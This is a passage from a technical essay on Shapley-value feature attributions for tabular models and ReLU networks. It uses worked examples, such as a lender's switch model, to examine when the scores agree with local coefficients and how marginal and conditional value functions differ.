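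X₆ has no coefficient in either box, so its score comes only from the first term. The factor in front is 1/(1/2) − 1 = 1 for the box that contains x and 0 − 1 = −1 for the other. The weighted sums are (x₁ + x₂)/4 and (x₃ + x₄)/4, and their difference is the score in the table.

The formula also limits how much credit can come from one distant box. Suppose m features have values outside the box, and feature i is not among them. Feature i gets credit for its coefficient there only in orders where it comes before all m, which make up 1/(m + 1) of all orders. With three such features, each with an even chance of falling inside its interval, and no other restrictions, the multiplier is 1/4 · 1/8 = 1/32, compared with 1/4 in the switch model. These small contributions may still add up, because a model can have a great many boxes. The theorem as it stands does not cover ReLU networks, since their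 linear regions usually have slanted sides.

Amoukou and Brunel conclude that Shapley values can credit a feature that is neither locally active nor "globally important", their term for features that define the sides of the boxes.

### Two applicants with identical scores

In his thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Ibrahim Amoukou (2023) calls an earlier version of the theorem an impossibility result because he takes it to show that the active coefficients "cannot be retrieved using Local Shapley Values". The formula alone doesn't quite prove this. It shows that the scores depend on other regions' coefficients, but a reader might still be able to work out from the scores which features are active.

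The switch model settles that question. Consider two applicants:

| | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ | X₅ | X₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant's values | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second applicant's values | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values of both | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0 | −0.15 |

The model outputs 0.3 for both applicants, and their six Shapley scores are identical. The locally active features are X₁ and X₂ for the first applicant and X₃ and X₄ for the second, so no rule that uses only the scores and the prediction can identify the active features correctly for both. Someone who also had the input values and knew what X₆ does could tell the applicants apart, but that person would already know which formula applies.

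### Exact values and independent features

The scores above are exact, so X₃'s credit does not come from estimation error. More samples or a better estimator would only bring an estimate closer to x₃/4. Amoukou and colleagues reached the switch example after working on estimation error. They had trained a random forest on five correlated features and compared two estimators with accurate reference values. The relative errors, summed over the features, averaged 3.31 for TreeSHAP, the standard tool for tree models, and 0.90 for their own estimator.

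Correlation doesn't explain X₃'s credit either, because the features in the switch model are independent. Correlation causes a different problem, which Merrick and Taly (2019) illustrate in *The Explanation Game* (a later paper by Marques-Silva and colleagues has the same title). In their example, a moving company's model recommends every man and no woman, and all the good lifters in the data are men. For a man who lifts well, the conditional value function gives sex and lifting ability 0.05 each, although the model ignores lifting ability. The marginal value function corrects this by giving sex 0.10 and lifting ability 0. It can't remove X₃'s credit, because the two value functions are identical when the features are independent.

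*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) also finds a problem when features are independent. Its example is a model that multiplies d independent features, each with mean zero. The average output is zero unless every feature is known, so each feature receives a Shapley value of f(x)/d. If two features have values of 10 and 0.1, both receive 0.5, although the output changes by 0.1 per unit of the first and by 10 per unit of the second.

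### A principle for sound attribution

Calling X₃'s score an error requires a standard that the score fails to meet. Amoukou and Brunel propose that a local attribution should give no importance to a feature that neither influences the model's output nor depends statistically on features that do. When features are independent, the second condition always holds, so any feature without influence should score zero.

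X₃'s score violates the principle only if "influences" means local activity. If the word means global dependence, X₃ does influence the switch model, and its score is consistent with the principle. Requiring local activity is reasonable for a method described as local, but it assumes an answer to the question in dispute.

The local reading, if applied consistently, also rules out credit for X₆, and Amoukou and Brunel exclude such features when they score methods in their experiments. Their principle is most convincing for features like X₃, which neither appear in the active formula nor help select it.

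Their second argument doesn't depend on the principle. They see no strong justification for averaging over every set of features, since some sets predict the output poorly and add noise. This objection applies exactly to the switch model, where all of the credit for X₃ comes from the sets that leave out X₆ and so mix the two formulas.

Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *VARSHAP* that, with the whole dataset as background, SHAP's scores may describe average effects instead of the model's sensitivity near the case being explained. Their example is a factor that affects one group of patients differently from the general population.

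### The case for comparing with the average

The defence starts from the fact that the scores are measured against the average prediction for everybody, including people to whom the model applies the other formula. Merrick and Taly give the fullest version of this defence. They draw on psychological research which found that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. On their account, the scores explain why the model gave this prediction in contrast to its predictions for a set of reference cases.

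They support this with a theorem that, under the marginal value function, the Shapley values against a background distribution are the average of the Shapley values against each individual reference case. The comparison between the applicant and one reference customer r starts from r's values and replaces them with the applicant's, one at a time. The steps in between produce mixed inputs, with some values from the applicant and the rest from r.

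For an applicant with negative X₆, the comparisons in the switch model come out as follows:

| Reference customer | Score of X₁ | Score of X₃ |
|---|---|---|
| X₆ negative | x₁ − r₁ | 0 |
| X₆ positive | (x₁ − r₁)/2 | (x₃ − r₃)/2 |

Half of the references come from each group and their values average zero, so averaging over all the references gives 3x₁/4 and x₃/4, as before. All of the credit for X₃ therefore comes from comparisons with customers in the other group.

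In the lender's version of the model, a new customer asks why she scored 0.3 when the average is 0. Her savings and repayment history are excellent and would have earned 1.7 under the formula for existing customers, but they do not count for new ones. The attribution credits them with 0.225 and 0.2, and assigns -0.35 to her being a new customer. Read as a comparison, these values give her the true and useful explanation that her strongest points did not count because she is a new customer. The gradient would give her information only about income and debt.

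Merrick and Taly argue that the person asking for an explanation should deliberately choose relevant references. If grading software gives a student a B+, the natural comparison is with work that received an A−, not with every submission. They tried this on a LendingClub model that had rejected a high-income borrower. When the references were all applications, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received 0.00. When the references were only accepted applications, they received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 respectively. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest score in both cases, at 0.10 and 0.11. In a similar example from the textbook chapter *Shapley Values*, a model judges a penguin unlikely to be female, and the explanation changes if the penguin is compared only with others of its species.

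They also warn that an average over references can obscure large differences between them. In a model of whether adults earn more than $50,000, capital gains received a mean score of −0.03 for one person. They then grouped the references by the attributions that resulted. Capital gains scored −0.70 against a group containing 4.4% of the references and almost nothing against the rest, so that group accounts for nearly the whole mean. The 0.225 for X₃ is a similar average, since half of the comparisons give X₃ exactly zero. An auditor who saw the individual comparisons would notice that the credit comes from only one group of customers.

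### Where the applicant's own value enters

The contrastive reading explains why the other formula matters to the comparison, since that formula produced the reference customer's prediction, but not why the applicant's own savings, x₃, should matter. In the switch model, the applicant's prediction is x₁ + x₂, and the prediction for a reference customer with positive X₆ is r₃ + r₄. The difference to be explained is x₁ + x₂ − r₃ − r₄, which includes the reference customer's savings, r₃, but not the applicant's.

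The applicant's savings, X₃, affect the Shapley calculation only through inputs that mix her values with another person's. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) describes a marginal Shapley value as the expected change in output when we take a random person, give them the applicant's values for a random set of features, and then set one more feature to hers. X₃ changes the output in this procedure when the person still has a positive X₆, as when an existing customer is given the new customer's savings. Changing x₃ from 0.9 to −0.9 therefore reverses the sign of its score, even though both predictions in the comparison stay the same.

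A defender can reply that the hypothetical customer is informative, as it was for the applicant with excellent savings. But the score then also reflects how her savings would have affected the model's output in the other group, and we don't need to know that to answer "Why 0.3 instead of the average?"

Credit for X₆ is easier to justify than credit for X₃, although neither feature is locally active. If we keep the applicant's other values and draw X₆ from the background, the average output rises from 0.3 to 1.0, so her own value of X₆ does lower the prediction relative to that average.

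Kumar and colleagues give a similar example with a single feature. The model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², and x is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the feature scores 2 even though the slope there is zero. The positive score is misleading as a guide to changing x, because raising x further would lower the output, but it is correct as a comparison with the average. A zero local coefficient therefore doesn't by itself make a contrastive score wrong. The score for X₃ is a problem because the value of X₃ makes no difference to either side of the comparison.

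Kumar and colleagues also question comparing a prediction with the average prediction. No possible case may receive the average, and then nobody would have expected it. They also doubt that averaging every possible contrast is a sensible summary, since people usually select the contrasts that matter. They borrow an example about beetles whose wings grow long at certain temperatures if they carry either of two mutations. People cite the temperature, which is necessary, rather than either mutation, while a Shapley value divides the credit among all three. For a beetle with both mutations, compared with one that has neither and lives at another temperature, the temperature gets 2/3 of the credit and each mutation gets 1/6. This is closer to what people say than the example suggests, because the temperature ranks first, but the mutations still get a third of the credit.

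### What each side has to concede

The critics have to accept that 0.225 is the correct Shapley value of X₃ and violates none of Shapley's four properties. Theorem 2.1 describes how the scores depend on other regions, which is an objection only given a further premise about what a local score should measure. The critics also have to accept that the score carries some information about the model. Merrick and Taly prove that, if the value function is marginal, a feature the model ignores everywhere scores zero under any background. An exact non-zero score for postcode therefore shows that the lender's model responds to postcode at some input, though possibly one that resembles no real customer.

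Defenders have to give up the claims that a non-zero score identifies a feature the model used for this person and that a larger score means a larger role in the formula that applied. At x, X₃ scores three times as much as X₁, even though X₁ is in the formula and X₃ is not. Their position also requires that someone has chosen the comparison. In software that draws its background from the whole dataset, the comparison is set by default, and users may not notice. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents and still relied on it to judge whether a model was ready for use.

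The auditor cannot tell from the postcode score of −0.3 whether the lender used postcode in the formula that turned this applicant down or uses it only for customers in a different group. In the second case, the applicant would have been turned down at any address.

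## When Shapley values and local coefficients agree in a ReLU network

The switch model jumps at X₆ = 0, which Theorem 2.1 of Amoukou and Brunel allows as long as the function is linear on boxes. A ReLU network is continuous, and its linear regions usually have slanted sides because a hidden unit turns on where a weighted sum of several features crosses zero.

Very few functions belong to both classes. Suppose a continuous function is linear on boxes, and two boxes meet along the face x₆ = 0. Their formulas must agree on that face for all values of the other features, so those features must have the same coefficients on both sides. Only the coefficient of X₆ can change. The same holds at every face, so each feature's coefficient depends only on that feature's own value. The function is therefore a sum of one-variable functions, and no feature can switch another on or off. We therefore have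 to check separately whether X₃ can still get its misplaced credit in a ReLU network.

### A switch built from ReLUs

It can. Take a large number M and consider

ReLU(x₁ − M·ReLU(x₆)) − ReLU(−x₁ − M·ReLU(x₆)).

If x₆ is negative, the inner ReLU outputs 0, which leaves ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) = x₁. If x₆ is greater than 1/M, then M·x₆ is greater than 1. Since x₁ lies between −1 and 1, both outer ReLUs output 0, and so does the expression. As x₆ rises from 0 to 1/M, the expression shrinks steadily from x₁ to 0.

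A second term of this kind handles x₂. Two more, with −x₆ in place of x₆, handle x₃ and x₄. The sum of the four terms equals the switch model except where x₆ is between −1/M and 1/M, a strip that contains 1% of inputs when M = 100. The network needs only fourteen ReLUs in two hidden layers.

At x = (0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, −0.5), the local coefficients are still (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The Shapley value of a positive x₃ is now x₃/4 + x₃²/(8M), where the second term comes from background cases inside the strip. For M = 100, X₃ scores 0.226, compared with 0.225 in the model with the jump. X₃ still gets a positive score despite its zero coefficient when the switch is more gradual. With M = 4, the strip is 25 times wider and the score rises to 0.250.

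### One network and three backgrounds

A smaller network shows how much depends on the background. Let

f = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1),

and explain the input (0.5, 0.6, 0.2). The sum inside the ReLU is −0.2, so the unit is off, the output is 0.5, and the local coefficients are (1, 0, 0).

The background is now the single reference input (0, 1, 1), where the unit is on and the output is 1. Revealing x₁ adds 0.5 in every order. The ReLU term outputs 1 when neither x₂ nor x₃ is revealed, 0.6 when only x₂ is, 0.2 when only x₃ is, and 0 when both are. So x₂ contributes −0.4 if it comes before x₃ and −0.2 if it comes after, which average to a score of −0.3. By the same arithmetic, x₃ gets −0.7, the largest score in absolute value, even though it has no local effect.

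With the background (0, 0, 0), the unit stays off throughout, and the scores are 0.5, 0 and 0.

| Background | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Score of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1) | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0.1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

In the last row, the unit is off at both the background and the explained input, yet x₂ and x₃ get credit. The credit comes from the mixed input that takes x₂ = 0.6 from the explained input and x₃ = 0.5 from the background. Their sum is 1.1, so the unit turns on.

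### A condition for agreement

The zero background works because every mixed input stays in the active region. Whenever that happens, only one linear formula is involved, and the result for linear models applies:

φᵢ = aᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ),

where aᵢ is the local coefficient and rᵢ is the background value. If the background is a dataset and the condition holds for every row, rᵢ becomes the background mean. Every locally inactive feature then scores exactly zero.

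*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (Villani and McBurney, 2023) states this result as a lemma, on the condition that the masked input stays in the region for every set of features. Its proof assumes only that the input and the background share a region. That would be enough if regions were axis-aligned boxes, since a box that contains both points also contains every masked input. It is not enough for regions with slanted boundaries, as the last row of the table shows. A convex region contains the straight line between the two points, which is the path that integrated gradients follows, but masked inputs lie at the corners of a box around that line and can fall outside the region.

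Li and Cui (2019), in *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks*, give an example with a single unit, ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 1). The unit is off at both the input (−1, 2, −1) and the zero background, so the output is 0 at both and there is no difference to explain. But revealing x₂ first raises the output to 3, and averaging each input's contribution over the six orders gives scores of −1/6, 4/3 and −7/6. Li and Cui consider such nonzero scores an advantage for training. A unit that is off has a gradient of zero and stops learning, so they replace the gradient with one derived from Shapley values, which never vanishes. However, because a unit that is off can still produce nonzero scores, the scores are misleading about which units are on.

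An auditor could test the condition without trying all 2^d mixed inputs. Linear inequalities, one per hidden unit, define the active region, and *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) gives a layer-by-layer formula for computing them. For each inequality, the auditor sets every feature to whichever of its two values, the applicant's or the background's, brings the unit closer to switching. If the unit doesn't switch even then, no mixed input can switch it. In the small network with background (0, 0.1, 0.5), the worst choice gives 0.6 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.1, which is positive, so the test fails. With 128 hidden units, 8 features and 100 background rows, the test needs about 100,000 multiplications.

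The scores can agree with the formula even when the test fails. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* points out that several neighbouring regions can share one linear function, for example when an entire layer outputs zero. Regions also share a function in the ReLU switch. When x₁ changes sign while x₆ is negative, one outer unit turns off and another turns on, but the formula remains x₁. Errors can also cancel across the background. In the small network, the reference (0, 0.9, 0) gives x₂ and x₃ scores of −0.05 and 0.05. The reference in the last row of the table gives the same scores with the signs reversed, so a background made of these two references gives both features a score of zero.

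### When a mixed input crosses a boundary

Villani and McBurney also prove a general formula that doesn't require the mixed inputs to stay in one region. Consider a step that reveals feature i. Let z be the mixed input before the step, with coefficients aₖ and constant b in its region, and write aₖ⁺ and b⁺ for the coefficients and constant that apply after the step. The output changes by

(b⁺ − b) + aᵢ⁺xᵢ − aᵢrᵢ + Σ (aₖ⁺ − aₖ)zₖ,

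where the sum runs over all the other features. (The theorem as printed leaves the revealed features out of this sum, although the proof includes them.) The Shapley value is the weighted average of these changes.

In the small network with background (0, 1, 1), revealing x₂ after x₃ moves the input from the region with formula x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1 to the region with formula x₁. The constant rises by 1, the x₂ term falls from 1 to 0, and the x₃ term falls from 0.2 to 0, so the output changes by −0.2. Part of x₂'s score therefore comes from x₃ dropping out of the formula.

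Villani and McBurney present their results as a way to compute exact Shapley values with little computation. That holds for their lemma when its condition is met, but the general formula still requires the linear model at every mixed input, which takes at least as much computation as running the network on all of them.

There is a simpler way to write the same quantity, because the network is continuous. As feature i moves from rᵢ to xᵢ with everything else fixed, the output changes by the distance moved times the average slope along the way, and the slope at each point is the local coefficient of i there. Averaging over all orders gives

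φᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) · (average coefficient of i along these moves).

With background (0, 1, 1), x₂ moves from 1 to 0.6. If x₃ is still 1, the unit stays on for the whole move and the average coefficient is 1. If x₃ is already 0.2, the unit turns off halfway, at x₂ = 0.8, and the average is 0.5. The average of the two cases is 0.75, and 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.3, as before.

For a single reference, the Shapley value is therefore a distance times a weighted average of the feature's coefficients in various regions, of which the active region may be only one. A feature gets credit only if its coefficient is non-zero somewhere along these moves. This is how X₆ can get credit in the ReLU switch although its coefficient is zero on both sides of the thin strip. Its whole score of −0.35 comes from inside the strip, where its coefficient can be as large as 200 in absolute value when M = 100.

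### Scores that vary where the output is flat

Slanted boundaries have another effect, which Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) show in an appendix to *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*. Their example is f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the unit square. The line x₁ = x₂ cuts the square into two triangles. In one the output is x₁ − x₂, and in the other it is 0. If the features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, their formula for the score of x₁ in the flat triangle becomes

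φ₁ = x₁²/4 − (1 − x₂)²/4 − 1/12.

The score of x₂ is the same with the signs of the two squared terms reversed.

| Input | Output | Local coefficients | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0 | (0, 0) | −0.083 | −0.083 |
| (0.7, 0.9) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.037 | −0.203 |

Moving from one of these inputs to the other leaves the prediction and the formula unchanged, but it changes the sign of one score and more than doubles the other. The squares appear because raising x₁ affects the average output in two ways when only x₁ is revealed. It turns the unit on for more of the background, and it raises the output wherever the unit is already on.

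Box-shaped regions do not produce such curves. Filom and colleagues prove that a tree model, which outputs a constant in each box, has marginal Shapley values that are constant in each box of a grid. They add that if a function is linear on each box, its scores are also linear on each box of such a grid, like the score 3x₁/4 in the switch model. But in a ReLU network, the scores can vary in a way that matches nothing in the active region's formula. With a finite background dataset, the curve becomes a series of straight segments that bends wherever x₁ passes the x₂ value of a background row, so a larger dataset brings it closer to the smooth curve.

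### How small the regions are

Agreement is guaranteed only if the mixed inputs stay in the active region, so the size of that region relative to the distance to the background matters. Villani and McBurney remark that masking a feature will usually move the input into a different region, but they don't measure this.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, provide indirect evidence. They trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and counted the regions along lines through the origin and a training image. The count was close to the number of hidden units before training and stayed within a small factor of it afterwards, far below the theoretical maximum. They also measured the distance from each of 10,000 random inputs to the nearest region boundary. The average distance stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n throughout training,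 where n is the number of hidden units. Results were similar for training and test images.

For a network with three hidden layers of 64 units, the distance to the nearest boundary is 0.002 to 0.008. If pixels run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel from black to white moves the input a distance of 1. This comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, since changing a single pixel may not move the input toward the nearest boundary. But a mixed input usually changes many pixels at once.

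More recent work has counted regions exactly. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, examined a plane through three images from different classes, as Hanin and Rolnick had done. Gaines and Bi listed every region of small networks in the whole input space.

| Network | Where the regions were counted | Number of regions |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers of 64, digits (Hanin and Rolnick) | Part of a plane through three images | about 40,000 |
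| Digit classifier (Muthivhi and van Zyl) | Part of a plane through three images | 12,817 |
| Clothing classifier (Muthivhi and van Zyl) | Part of a plane through three images | 78,178 |
| Five inputs, one layer of 16 (Gaines and Bi) | Whole input space | about 6,900 |
| Five inputs, four layers of 16 (Gaines and Bi) | Whole input space | about 5 million |

Gaines and Bi could not count all the regions of a house-price network with only 8 inputs and 128 hidden units, and stopped after 8 million. The number of regions also depends on the training method. On the clothing images, SimCLR, which learns from images without labels, produced 8,080 regions, about a tenth as many as the classifier, and reached 76% accuracy instead of 80%.

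The regions where real cases lie may be larger than these totals suggest. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites studies in which the regions near the training data are relatively simple or become simpler during training. This helps a method that uses only inputs close to the applicant's more than it helps Shapley values, which rely on mixed inputs that combine two people's data and can be far from any real case.

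Even when the count is high, the disagreement may be small, because two neighbouring regions normally differ in the state of a single unit and so may have almost the same coefficients. Gaines and Bi also prove that a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, where d is the number of inputs, whatever the size of the network. Their five-input networks with four layers of 16 units had millions of regions, but any region could be reached from any other by crossing at most about 71 boundaries. The evidence on region sizes makes exact agreement with the local formula unlikely for typical backgrounds, but measuring the disagreement requires comparing the scores with the coefficients.

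### When every coefficient is non-zero

So far, the features to recover have been those with non-zero local coefficients. This target is clear in the switch model, where four of the six coefficients are exactly zero, but in an ordinary trained network every feature would usually have a non-zero coefficient.

A local coefficient is exactly zero only if no path of active units connects the feature to the output, or if the paths' contributions cancel, as they did for x₂ in the two-unit network at the start. After training, these contributions almost never cancel exactly. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) describes the case where an entire layer switches off, but this rarely happens. Nearly every feature is therefore locally active at nearly every input, unless pruning or something similar has set weights to exactly zero.

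A yes-or-no comparison then becomes trivial. Adding 0.001x₂ + 0.001x₃ to the small network changes its local coefficients at (0.5, 0.6, 0.2) to (1, 0.001, 0.001). With background (0, 1, 1), the Shapley values are 0.5, −0.3004 and −0.7008. All three features are active and have non-zero scores, so the scores correctly identify every active feature. But x₃ ranks first by absolute score, although its coefficient is a thousandth of that of x₁.

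For trained networks, the useful question is whether the scores reflect the sizes of the coefficients. The coefficients must first be put on a common scale, because the coefficient of income becomes a thousand times larger if the lender records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars. An auditor can multiply each coefficient by the feature's standard deviation, or by the feature's difference from its background value, as in aᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). To produce a list of features, the auditor must also choose a cutoff below which a coefficient counts as negligible. The scale and the cutoff both affect which features are on the list.

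A local coefficient can also be non-zero for a pixel the network has learned nothing about. Suppose a corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to its input, so the weights on this pixel keep their random initial values unless something else, such as weight decay, shrinks them. The pixel's local coefficient is then non-zero. Its Shapley value is exactly zero whenever the pixel is black in both the image and the background, because switching from the background value to the image value changes nothing. The coefficient correctly describes the effect of brightening the pixel, but the Shapley value better reflects what distinguishes one ordinary image from another.

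### Computing exact values for a network

Exact Shapley values are useful for comparison with coefficients in a trained network because they rule out estimation error as the cause of a mismatch. Computing them is #P-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult search problem. The obvious method evaluates every set of features, and the SHAP package includes an optimised version of it.

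Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, introduce an algorithm called VeriSHAP that can avoid most of these evaluations. It borrows a technique from neural network verification, the field that proves limits on what a network can output. The steps are:

1. Start with all sets of features in one group, and compute a lower and an upper limit on the network's average output over every mixed input in the group.
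2. Convert these limits into limits on each Shapley value, using the total Shapley weight of the group.
3. Split the group in two, according to whether a chosen feature is revealed, and compute new limits for each half.
4. Keep splitting the groups with the most remaining uncertainty until the limits are close enough or meet.

The algorithm doesn't need to split groups for a linear model, because a feature's contribution is the same in every set. It can also stop early for a ReLU network if each group of mixed inputs falls within a single linear region. The condition for agreement with the local formula therefore also makes exact scores easy to compute. When the mixed inputs are spread over many regions, the algorithm may have to split until each group contains a single set.

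Boetius and colleagues tested VeriSHAP on small networks trained on tabular data, with 100 background rows and a ten-minute limit per case. The times below are medians over ten cases.

| Features | Dataset | Evaluating every set | VeriSHAP, exact | VeriSHAP, within 1% of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | German credit | 9 s | 20 s | 19 s |
| 23 | Credit card default | out of memory | 133 s | 132 s |
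| 25 | Cars | out of memory | 316 s | 213 s |
| 30 | Breast cancer | out of memory | not finished | 322 s |

On a sonar dataset with 60 features, VeriSHAP found limits within 10% of the output in 13 seconds, but not within 1%. It failed to reach even 10% on three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features. The network for the 56-feature dataset had only two hidden layers of four units, so a small network can still be hard. On a mushroom dataset, the running time grew only in proportion to the number of weights, up to a hidden layer of 32,768 units. Boetius and colleagues suggest that the larger networks had learned much the same decision boundary as the smaller ones.

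Their largest exact result is for a digit image divided into 64 square patches, with black as the background. There are more than 10¹⁹ sets of patches, but the algorithm finished in 34 seconds because the output was constant across many of them. A lender's network with 30 inputs would be near the limit for tabular data. If it behaved like the breast cancer network, the auditor could learn in about five minutes whether the postcode score of −0.3 was accurate to within 1% of the model's output. The auditor could then compare the score with the postcode's local coefficient without worrying about sampling error.

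## Whether a globally irrelevant feature can receive credit

Amoukou and Brunel conclude from Theorem 2.1 that Shapley values can assign importance to a feature that is "globally irrelevant" as well as locally inactive. This could easily be read to mean that postcode can have a nonzero Shapley value even if a lender's model ignores it for every applicant. Whether that can happen depends on the meaning of "globally irrelevant", which people use in at least four ways.

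| A feature is globally irrelevant if | Such features in the switch model | Can it have a non-zero marginal score? |
|---|---|---|
| it defines no region boundary | X₁ to X₅ | Yes |
| the function ignores it everywhere | X₅ | No |
| the function ignores it on realistic data | X₅ | Yes, if some mixed inputs are unrealistic |
| its average importance is small | X₅, and also X₃ and X₄ if their formula is rare | Yes, in individual cases |

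Amoukou and Brunel use the definition in the top row, so only X₆ is globally important in the switch model. X₃ and X₄ count as globally irrelevant, although the output depends on both whenever X₆ is positive. So do X₁ and X₂, even at the input where they produce the whole prediction. An ordinary linear model has one region and no boundaries, so all its features would be globally irrelevant, however large their coefficients.

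The definition also depends on how we draw the boxes. If we split each box of the switch model at X₅ = 0 and keep the same formula on both sides, the function doesn't change, but X₅ becomes globally important.

So the credit that X₃ receives at x goes to a feature that the function does use somewhere. For the functions Theorem 2.1 covers, a feature that the function ignores everywhere gets a score of exactly zero. If no box restricts a feature, the factor in the first term is 1/1 − 1 = 0 for every box. If its coefficient is also zero in every box, the second term is zero too.

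### Why an ignored feature scores zero

The same holds for any model under the marginal value function, and the proof is short. Suppose the output of f never changes with feature i, and let S be any set of features that leaves out i. Before and after we reveal i, the value function is

v(S) = E[f(x_S, Xᵢ, X_rest)] and v(S ∪ {i}) = E[f(x_S, xᵢ, X_rest)].

Both averages run over the same background rows. For each row, the two inputs differ only in feature i, so f gives the same output for both. The averages are therefore equal, feature i contributes nothing to any set, and its Shapley value is zero. This holds for any background, even when features depend on each other. Sundararajan and Najmi show the same result for a single reference input, then show that it still holds after averaging over many.

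This is useful in practice for models that add up many decision trees. By linearity, a feature's score is the sum of its scores from the individual trees, and a tree that does not split on the feature contributes nothing. The algorithms in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* therefore consider only the features on which each tree splits.

The proof covers only exact scores. KernelExplainer estimates scores from a sample of feature sets, and within that sample the presence of a feature the model ignores can correlate by chance with high or low outputs. A very small score for postcode may therefore be sampling error.

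### What correlation does to the conditional version

The proof fails for the conditional value function because revealing a feature the model ignores can change the expected values of the other features. For example, suppose the model is f = X₁, the two features are standard Gaussians with correlation 0.8, and the input to explain is (1, 1). Given only that X₂ = 1, the expected value of X₁ is 0.8.

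| Revealed features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Under the conditional version, X₂ adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it scores 0.4. X₁ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so it scores 0.6. Under the marginal version, X₁ scores 1 and X₂ scores 0.

Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, give the general formula for two features. If the model computes g(X₁), the ignored X₂ scores

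½ · ( E[g(X₁) | X₂ = x₂] − E[g(X₁)] ).

Everything in this formula except g comes from the data, so the score can change sign when the data change. If the correlation were −0.8 in another population, the same model would give X₂ a score of −0.4 at (1, 1). Mohseni and colleagues also show that if m features encode the same information and the model uses only one of them, all m get the same score. The feature the model uses gets 1/m of the credit it would have had alone.

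Janzing and colleagues explain that this does not violate the null player property, because revealing X₂ changes the conditional value function. Users, however, care whether the model depends on X₂.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the effect in a model of diabetes progression, trained on three-quarters of a 442-patient dataset. They used Lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and the model kept only three of the ten features. The other seven still received non-zero conditional scores.

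They also describe a problem with estimating these scores directly from the data. If a patient's value for every feature is unique, any one value identifies the patient. Whichever feature comes first then gets the entire difference between the prediction and the average, so every feature gets the same score, whatever the model computes. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. Treating similar values as equal avoids the problem, but then the scores depend on how similar the values have to be.

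Mohseni and colleagues tried to confirm the 1/m result on malware detectors by adding exact copies of features. With one copy each of 20 features, the originals lost 49.5% of their credit in one type of tree model, close to the predicted half. This evidence is limited because a model that splits on the copies is using them, so part of the shift may reflect a change in the model rather than credit for ignored features. The paper attributes the uneven results of a second tree model to how that model chooses among exact duplicates when it splits.

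### Is credit for an ignored feature a mistake?

Janzing and colleagues think it is a mistake to give X₂ credit, because setting that input by hand would not change the program's output. They also tested marginal and conditional Shapley values on linear models and found the marginal scores far more accurate. But they measured accuracy as distance from aᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), which is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the marginal scores were bound to do better.

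Sundararajan and Najmi are concerned about fairness audits. Suppose a lender is not allowed to use postcode, and its model doesn't use it. Postcode's conditional score could still be large, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the model responds to postcode.

Chen and colleagues see an advantage in the same behaviour. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not in the model. Its marginal score was zero, but its conditional score was not, because it correlates with features the model uses. If the missing feature were sensitive, a nonzero conditional score could reveal that the model depends on it indirectly. They add that a simple correlation analysis can also find features that stand in for a sensitive one.

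The best argument for the conditional version comes from Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Suppose two features, X₁ and X₂, are equal in every real case, so the models f = X₁ and f = X₂ make the same prediction for every applicant. The marginal version gives all the credit to X₁ in the first model and to X₂ in the second, while the conditional version splits the credit equally in both. Frye and colleagues conclude that conditional scores measure how a model depends on the information in a feature, while marginal scores partly reflect how someone happened to write the formula.

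Frye and colleagues support this with a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then trained the network further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data, but the marginal score for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero. The conditional scores of the two networks were similar. They regard this kind of retraining as a way to hide bias from an audit.

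A marginal score of zero for sex does not show that the model treats men and women alike, because other inputs can stand in for sex. But the new network may well have stopped responding to the input for sex, and the conditional score cannot settle whether it has. With correlation 0.8, the models f = X₁ and f = ⅔X₂ both give X₂ a conditional score of 0.4 at (1, 1), although the first ignores X₂ and the second uses only X₂. The auditor needs the marginal version to find out whether the lender uses postcode as an input, but can check whether applicants from some postcodes do worse by comparing their predictions directly.

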